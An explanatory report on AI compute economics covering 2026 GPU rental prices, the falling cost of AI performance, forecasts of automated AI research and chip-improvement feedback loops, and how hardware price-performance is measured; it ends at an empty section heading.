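GPU rents rose in 2026, although many people in late 2025 had expected them to keep falling. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported in October 2025 that renting an H100 could cost 88% less than in January 2024, and that the software company Cast AI expected a further sharp drop. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour that October to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By July, spot prices were more than 40% above their February low, by Dwarkesh Patel's figures.

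Rents kept rising into the autumn. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used data from the price tracker Ornn to find that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%, 111% and 143% from the same source, so only the direction and rough size of the increases are reliable. An index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), nearly three times the $1 that Dylan Patel's calculation gives for a market with plenty of new chips.

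Prices were even higher in the largest deals. Google agreed to pay SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a filing described in Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures $920 million monthly Google deal*. That comes to about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Dwarkesh Patel said this was roughly twice the spot price and took it as a sign of how much large developers must pay for big, secure clusters.

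However, the price is an imperfect measure of scarcity. It includes other processors and memory, and after the end of 2026 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to NewsGhana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*. Google described the deal as a temporary way to meet unexpectedly high demand, and presumably paid extra for speed and flexibility.

In November the rental market for AI chips reversed and prices fell. *AI算力市場變天？*, from Taiwan's NOWnews, relayed a report by The Information in which an executive at one AI company said that rents on some multi-year contracts for advanced Nvidia chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and SpaceX cut its spot quotes for Blackwell chips by about 30%. At one trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.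 The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in early December that some AI start-ups had rented more capacity than they needed and were trying to pass it on.

These reports don't yet amount to a collapse. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November. That fall is small next to the rises earlier in the year. Elon Musk says rents are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for large, well-connected clusters. His claim is weak evidence because SpaceX, which he heads, sells such clusters, but frontier developers do need them. Spot prices had also fallen before and recovered. finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) reported that the B200's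 spot price fell 31% in three weeks in June. By October it was far above its January level.

### Why the shortage might not last

Rents could be lower than Dwarkesh Patel expects even if AI becomes as capable as he expects, because ten million additional software engineers would probably lower the price of software engineering. He replies that, according to economists, skilled immigrants generally don't reduce wages in the long run, because they also create new work. But he concedes that this may not hold for such a large and sudden increase. One reader of his essay added that software is a special case, since AI can do most of the job without waiting for anything physical. A new drug still has to go through human trials, however fast an AI designs it. The reader thought the $250,000 might fall to $50,000 once AI took over coding. That would still be about $5.70 an hour, twice the H100's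 rent in October.

Whether rents rise depends on how fast the price of AI work falls as the supply grows. If better software lets a chip do twice as much work, the chip brings in more revenue only if the price of that work falls by less than half. According to TechCrunch's reporting, relayed by 世界新聞網 in *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, total spending on AI appeared to stall late in 2026, partly because use had not grown enough to offset lower prices per token. If this continued, it would undermine the argument that rents will keep rising.

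A few months of data aren't enough to settle the question, especially since token prices fell partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *AI* (2026), also quotes Ara Kharazian, chief economist of the payments company Ramp. Kharazian finds that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of work.

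Past predictions of scarcity have often failed because supply responded. In the best-known example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive in the decade to 1990. Ehrlich lost, although he would have won in some other decades. Dwarkesh Patel thinks chips are different because factories take longer to expand than mines and buyers have fewer substitutes. Events in 2026 partly support him, since ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 despite raising its output by more than 50% this year. But ASML also now plans to increase supply faster than Dylan Patel expected in March.

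A shortage can also turn into a glut. Cloud companies order chips up to three years ahead, before they know what customers will need, and customers afraid of missing out rent more than they can use. If demand then falls short, the extra chips arrive just as customers give up capacity, and rents drop quickly. Developers would get cheap computing for a few years, but chip makers would probably cancel orders for machines and factories, which would leave less capacity for the 2030s if demand recovered.

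## The view that AI progress will not wait for cheaper hardware

Nesov expects developers to run short of money for compute, and Dwarkesh Patel expects them to run short of chips. Other forecasters think AI could keep improving quickly in either case. They argue that the methods for building and running models improve much faster than chips do, and that AI will take over AI research before 2030, while compute is still growing fast. They also argue that AI could speed up hardware progress by designing better chips and eventually building the factories that make them.

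### How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Roodman found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter. The price of computing fell by a factor of only 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001, according to the report's figures as cited in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

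Epoch AI used five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science; two sets of math problems, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath; and two sets of puzzles, one on chess and one on unfamiliar games. For each score on each benchmark, the researchers looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at a given time. They counted the full cost of answering a question, which depends on the number of tokens a model uses and the price per token.

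Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond. A version of OpenAI's o3 model released in January 2025 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. (The score corrects for guessing. Random answers would be right a quarter of the time, so 75% on this scale means 81.25% correct answers.)

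That drop is roughly 80-fold a year, far more than the average. Prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given score, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, prices fall by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The price of solving mathematics problems also fell faster (16- to 19-fold a year) than the price of solving the game puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

Better chips explain little of this. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the remaining factor of about 9 must come from sources such as smaller models that do the same work, more efficient software or lower profit margins. AI prices can even fall while computing gets more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the cost of a given FrontierMath score barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in the middle of 2026, a year when GPU rents rose.

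Better methods also make training cheaper, though more slowly. Epoch AI assumed that methods improve threefold a year when it calculated the best length for a training run. If they do, and the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, then effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is slightly more than half the present rate, while compute alone would grow at about a fifth of its present rate.

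### Why this is not the price of new capability

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure covers only the cost of running models, and only for scores that some model has already reached. Developing a new capability can get more expensive even while existing ones get much cheaper to use, because the developer first has to pay for experiments and a large training run. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites another Epoch AI finding, that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

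Some of the fall in price may have causes other than better methods. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium when its model is the only one that reaches a given score, until competition brings the price down. One reader of their summary pointed out that AI companies also sell at a loss, so investors pay part of the customer's bill.

Developers may also train models specifically for well-known tests. Epoch AI added random elements to some of its tests to make this harder. According to Tom's Hardware, prices fell more slowly on those tests than on the others, which suggests that such training exaggerates the trend somewhat. But prices on the game puzzles still fell at least 7-fold a year.

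A broader price index shows a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected list prices for thousands of models and used 64 benchmarks to estimate their capability. It found that the price per token at a given level of capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%, but did not clearly fall in the first seven months of 2026. It also found no clear fall in the price per completed task.

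Epoch AI's estimate applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's cost comparison, too few to test Epoch AI's result. Few customers switch models constantly, so most will see their costs fall less than 13-fold a year.

Zhu also found that the entire fall came from new models offering more capability at similar prices. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. The trend therefore depends on hardware more than it appears to, because it continues only while developers can afford to make better models. Methods could make up for slower hardware progress only if they kept advancing at the frontier while compute grew slowly. That isn't certain, since developers use a lot of compute to find better methods.

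### How a model of automated AI research works

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to do more and more of this research. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates how much effective compute developers need to reach certain milestones, and how much faster they reach them as AI begins to help.

The first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the group started with the time horizons of AI systems, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests them. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The group extended the trend in these horizons and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Because nobody knows the right length, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*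 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures: how much AI speeds up software engineers' work, and how much revenue AI companies earn.

Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. This skill, called research taste in the model, includes choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher counts in the model as a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all the research on AI software without people.

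Research has diminishing returns because good ideas get harder to find as it advances. But the AI's research taste also improves, so it learns more from each experiment. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no extra compute. Otherwise progress slows until developers get more chips. In some of the group's simulations, superintelligence follows a Superhuman AI Researcher by a few months, while in others the acceleration fades for lack of compute.

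The model doesn't assume that compute will keep growing at its recent pace. The group thinks there is a significant chance that limits on chip production, investment and energy will soon slow that growth, which would delay the milestones. The model also leaves out any help AI might give in designing or making chips. So if AI has not taken over research by 2030, slower hardware progress would hold back AI progress in this model too. Automating research could take until well after 2030. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave even odds that coding would be fully automated by mid-2032, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

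### What the November 2026 forecasts rest on

The group now expects automation much sooner. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

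Their main evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models had improved their combined score on many tests by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

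METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup in AI progress, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If so, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

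The group used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the growth in automated research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| The full model, using only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

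The estimates are similar but not independent. Most rely on recent evidence about a single company, and a wrong guess about AI's share of the acceleration would affect several. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors.

The group's earlier forecasts have moved by years in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027* did. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

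The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

If it arrives by then, AI will take over AI research while the world's stock of chips is still growing quickly. Hardware price-performance in the 2030s would then have little effect on when the most important capabilities appear, though it would still affect how many automated researchers a company could run.

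### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

The strongest objection to this argument is that AI researchers would need compute for their experiments, just as human researchers do. Suppose a team takes one week to program an experiment and four weeks to run it. If AI did the programming instantly, each experiment would take four weeks instead of five, and the team could run 25% more experiments. If the team already programmed each experiment while the previous one was running, faster programming would not let it run any more.

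In the AI Futures Project's model, further improvements in coding matter less and less because compute for experiments runs short. Better research taste partly offsets this limit, since a team whose experiments are twice as informative learns twice as much from the same chips. The argument therefore depends on AI learning to judge research well and on how far better research can replace additional experiments. The evidence on the second point is still mixed.

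The METR study doesn't settle this. Anthropic's compute was growing several-fold a year during the period METR examined, so its researchers had many more chips for experiments as well as better AI. Progress could speed up under those conditions and still slow down once compute grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year. A Superhuman AI Researcher that arrived in 2027 would have a few years of fast compute growth ahead of it, but one that arrived in 2033 might not.

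### How AI could improve its own hardware

AI could also raise the 1.4 itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could help create better AI. All three researchers work at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI.

In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and how models use compute when they run. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories, and eventually mine and transport the raw materials.

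Whether a loop keeps speeding up depends on how much the work gains from extra research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note by the same authors, measures this gain with *r*, the number of times output doubles when the total effort put into it doubles. If a fixed share of the output goes back into the work, each doubling of effort takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, so progress accelerates, and 41% more time if *r* is 0.5, so progress slows down.

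| Feedback loop | Main delay | Estimated *r* | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, much less to improve an existing one with further training | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Weeks to start making a new design, but about a year to make as many chips as already exist | Comfortably above 1, perhaps 4 | About 65% |
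| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Above 1 | About 80% |

These probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The software estimate already partly accounts for limited experiment compute. Another review, which Davidson and colleagues cite, puts *r* for software between 0.5 and 2 after accounting for that limit, so it could easily be above or below 1. Loops that run together reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% for all three loops.

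The high *r* for chip technology comes from recent decades, when each doubling of all the resources ever put into hardware research gave about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. If researchers' thinking made up 60% of those resources, doubling that part alone would have given about three doublings, or an eightfold increase. At the usual growth rate of 1.4 times a year, an eightfold increase takes about six years.

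Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chip technology could multiply effective compute by about a million before reaching physical limits, which would take 41 years if it kept improving 1.4x a year. But the returns to research are probably falling, and chips may reach practical limits much sooner.

This argument depends on AI becoming good at chip research, which may be harder to automate than AI research. Davidson and colleagues point out that chip researchers pass on specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, so AI developers have little of it to train on. Chip research also involves more varied tasks, and many of its experiments have to be done physically. AI could therefore become the best AI researcher in the world years before it is equally good at making chips.

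### How long it takes for better designs to become chips

Even an AI that was excellent at chip research would have to wait for factories and machines. It could design new chips for existing factories fairly quickly. This would get more computing out of each wafer but would not increase the number of wafers. A new manufacturing process might need new equipment, and a new factory takes two to three years to build.

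How much this argument matters in the early 2030s therefore depends on when AI can take over chip research. If that happened at the end of 2027, the first chips it designs might be available in large numbers during 2029, and factories ordered in 2028 could open in 2030 or 2031. Hardware progress would then speed up about when Nesov expects spending to level off. If it happened only in 2032, new designs might become common by 2034, and new factories would open in 2034 or 2035. Until then, hardware would improve roughly as it does now.

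Davidson and colleagues think AI might shorten these delays, for example by inventing faster ways to build factories. AI would also have to speed up the production of chipmaking machines, because ASML already can't make enough EUV machines to meet demand.

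## How fast computing has got cheaper, and why the measurements differ

Nesov assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and Epoch AI uses 1.35 when it calculates how long a training run should last. Published measurements range from about 1.3 to 1.5, which would compound to a gain of between 14-fold and 58-fold over ten years. The estimates differ mostly because researchers count different things as performance and use different prices.

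### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

The most direct measurement is an August 2026 study by Epoch AI of 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese makers, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them:

*performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)*

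The more money buyers spent on a chip, the more it counts towards the average. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. AI chips can work with 32-, 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, and they usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers typically does 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by the number of bits gives 16,000 trillion in both cases. A chip therefore doesn't look better just because its maker quoted its speed for shorter numbers.

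On this measure, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

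Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times its performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

Some chips differ widely from the average in performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase at the end of 2025, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for export to China under US restrictions, delivers about a third as much per dollar as an H100. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of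 2025. Without it, that quarter's average would have been about 9% higher.

Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips, so its figures don't reflect later discounts or price rises. It also counts chips when they are sold, which may be months before they are used. Its data series ends in December 2025, before the shortages of 2026.

### Longer records

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between the mid-2000s and 2025. They found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and the speed of 32-bit arithmetic every 1.67 years. The speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI does not, doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years.

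Launch prices also rose, by about 15% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance, at 41% a year with 16-bit numbers and 31% with 32-bit numbers. Performance per watt grew faster than performance per dollar because the power a chip draws rose less than its price. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, 16-bit performance per watt grew 55% a year. The electricity needed for a given amount of computing has therefore fallen faster than the purchase price.

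In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including many made for video games, and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, the figure was 2.07 years, but some of that faster growth probably came from researchers moving to better GPUs. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years and thought anything below 2 implausible. Its newer figure of 1.7 years is below that limit, but it measures something different.

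| Study | Chips | Measure of performance | Growth per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 1.33 times | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs common in AI research | 32-bit operations | 1.40 times | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs to 2025 | 32-bit operations | 1.31 times | 2.5 years |
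| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs to 2025 | 16-bit operations | 1.41 times | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

### Why the rates differ

Number format has a large effect on the measured rate, even when the chips are the same. An earlier analysis by Asya Bergal, which Epoch AI's 2022 study reviews, found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers, every 3 years with 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years when the analysis counted a faster 16-bit instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI distrusted the last figure because it was based on about nine chips.

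Researchers also disagree about how to treat Tensor Cores, special circuits for the matrix calculations in AI models, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues use Tensor Core speeds for every chip that has them. Earlier Epoch AI work measured Tensor Cores and ordinary circuits separately, which is one reason it found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 30% a year, compared with the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Including Tensor Cores makes sense for measuring what AI developers could buy, but the first Tensor Cores brought a one-time jump that raises any trend spanning 2017.

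Estimates also depend on which price is used. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the same chip gave 25% more performance per dollar in 2025. A GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip, gives 2.2 times the performance per dollar of an H100 bought at the 2023 price, but only 1.76 times that of one bought at the 2025 price. Comparing chips at their launch prices therefore shows a bigger improvement between generations than comparing them at the prices buyers face when both are on sale.

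Launch prices are also hard to find. Nvidia usually doesn't publish them for its best data-centre chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes progress look slightly slower. In Epoch AI's August study, adjusting for inflation raised the estimated rate of progress from 45% to 49% a year.

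All of these studies count only the price of the chip or its module. Nesov's comparison also includes each chip's share of the servers and networking, and finds that a dollar buys about twice as much computing with Blackwell chips as with H100s. That gain is bigger than the one 2025 chip prices give, because the price of the rest of the system rose less than the price of the chip. Including the whole system can therefore raise the measured trend in some generations, and lower it in others if networks or memory become more expensive.

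Rates can also mislead when some are stated as falls in price and others as gains in performance per dollar. The economists Martin Baily, David Byrne and colleagues found that the price of GPU computing fell about 24% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. This 32% gain is slightly faster than Epoch AI's older estimate of 30% more performance per dollar each year.

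### How much comes from shorter numbers

Nvidia's best-known claim about its progress is a 1,000-fold gain in speed over eight years, sometimes called Huang's law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers. The P100 of 2016 does 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while the B200 of 2024 does 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The B200's figure also depends on sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed if at least two of every four values are zero.

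Using the usual rule that speed halves when the number of bits doubles, the comparison breaks down as follows:

*1,050 ≈ 2 (sparsity) × 4 (from 16 bits to 4) × 132 (speed with the same 16-bit numbers)*

Sparsity and shorter numbers account for a factor of 8, or 30% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Without them, the gain is 132-fold, and the annual improvement falls from 2.4 times to 1.84 times. Part of that 132-fold gain comes from Tensor Cores and from the B200's use of two large pieces of silicon instead of one. The B200 also costs much more than the P100. If it costs 5.5 times as much, as the GB300 does, a dollar buys about 24 times as much 16-bit computing as in 2016, far less than 1,000 times. That is still a fast improvement, at 1.49 times a year.

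If a model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, the same amount of silicon can do about four times as many operations, and the model takes up a quarter of the memory. But few bits are left to remove. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Chip makers may be able to go further, but only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1, and together they would give only about another factor of 4, even if models could tolerate the loss of accuracy. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that converting models to shorter numbers takes extra computing and often has to be adapted to the data and the task.

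Multiplying operations by bits should remove this effect, but it doesn't quite for the newest chips. Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GB300, does 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, which is 3.1 times as many rather than the usual twice as many. Multiplying by bits therefore gives 36,000 trillion bit-operations a second at 8 bits but 56,000 trillion at 4 bits. Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300 has about 200 times the P100's performance fits only the 4-bit speed, since the 8-bit speed would give less than 120 times.

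This affects the 49% trend because the GB300 accounted for more than half the money spent on chips at the end of 2025. Scoring that chip at its 8-bit speed, and leaving Epoch AI's other figures unchanged, lowers the trend to about 40% a year, almost exactly the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit numbers over two decades.

### Memory has improved more slowly

A chip can only calculate as fast as its memory supplies data. In Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, memory capacity has doubled every 3.3 years, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and chip, has doubled every 3.4 years. Both took more than twice as long to double as 16-bit computing speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* had also found that memory improved more slowly, doubling about every four years while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years.

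The number of 16-bit operations that a GPU can do for each byte it reads from memory has grown about 32% a year, or tenfold in eight years. Engineers call this widening gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth the memory wall. Chips with high-bandwidth memory have more memory and faster access to it, but they also cost more, so memory bandwidth per dollar has grown only about 8% a year, doubling every nine years. If bandwidth were all that mattered, computing would have got cheaper far more slowly than in any of the usual trends.

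The balance depends on the work. Training handles large batches of text at once, so a chip can do many operations with each parameter it reads. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each one. A single read can serve many users, but each conversation needs its own cache of intermediate results from the text so far. Longer conversations and more users need more memory, and the chip can run out of it while much of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

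Shorter numbers also reduce the memory a model needs. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers and 500 with 4-bit numbers. A B300 has 270 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model takes at least eight chips in the first case and two in the second. Serving users takes additional memory.

FLOP/s doesn't measure a chip's memory capacity. According to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*, AMD's new MI450X and MI455X have the same core computing capabilities and the same memory bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes a second, but the MI450X has 288 gigabytes of memory and the MI455X has 432. The MI455X can therefore hold larger models or serve more long conversations at once, even though the two chips are equal in FLOP/s.

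### Why FLOP/s misleads for running models

Epoch AI now uses a separate measure of how well chips run models. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. Each request in the assumed workload has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process.

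Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index to compare all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. Total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while total peak speed with 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the study, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the agent figure.

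Blackwell chips explain most of the difference. They supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents in mid-2026, but only 50% of its peak computing speed. By Epoch AI's index, a GB300 can serve 8 times as many agent requests as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The B300, a closely related chip, is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 at 8-bit arithmetic. The rest of the GB300's advantage comes from more memory, 4-bit arithmetic and faster links between chips. Nvidia connects 72 GB300s closely enough to share a model's parameters and users' caches.

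Memory has lagged behind computing speed for two decades, but in this one year the capacity to run agents grew faster than computing speed. Nvidia focused much of the Blackwell generation's improvement on the parts that had limited agents.

Most of the 4.6-fold growth came from companies buying more chips, so it doesn't measure price-performance. But the index can be combined with prices to estimate it. On the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, and Epoch AI's figures imply that it costs about one and a half times as much. That is about five times the capacity per dollar, compared with 2.3 times in Epoch AI's measure of operations times bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the chip's price excludes the network that makes part of the gain possible.

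The index is also a calculation, and real performance can be quite different from what it predicts. When Epoch AI checked it on Kimi K3, a large open model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate is still right if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but the 4.6 is too high if they come closer to their predicted speeds.

Tests on real systems show even larger gains for agents, but the results depend heavily on the test conditions. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. NVIDIA also reports gains of up to 15 times on one model and up to 80 times on another in a test run by SemiAnalysis.

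Measurements of the next generation, Vera Rubin, vary just as widely. In November 2026, ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reported Nvidia's results from MLPerf, a series of standard industry tests.

| Comparison | What was measured | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| H200 to B300 | Peak speed per chip, 8-bit numbers | 2.3 times |
| H200 to GB300 | Li's index, agent requests per chip | 8 times |
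| H200 to GB300 | Agent throughput per megawatt, by NVIDIA's figures | Up to 15 or 80 times, depending on the model |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Training speed per chip, reported by ServerNews | Up to 2 times |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Li's index, agent requests per chip | 2.2 times |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Agent throughput per watt at the same response speed, reported by ServerNews | More than 10 times |
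| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Agent throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens a second per user, by NVIDIA's figures | Up to 30 times |

The largest numbers come from demanding conditions that Nvidia chose to highlight. If each user must receive 160 tokens a second, an older system may serve only a few users at once, so a newer one looks far better. At slower speeds the older system can serve many more users, and the newer system's advantage shrinks. Most of these tests also measure output per unit of power, which matters when electricity is scarce but is a poor guide to a system's price. Nvidia's own figure for cost is smaller, at up to 10 times less per million tokens on a GB300 than on an H200.

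Better software also improves performance in ways that specifications don't show. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software alone made training about 20% faster on AMD's existing chips and 20 to 85% faster on Nvidia's, depending on the task. AI coding agents now do some of that tuning. A forecaster who includes these gains in the hardware trend has to leave them out of the estimate for better methods to avoid counting them twice.

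### What a forecaster can carry forward

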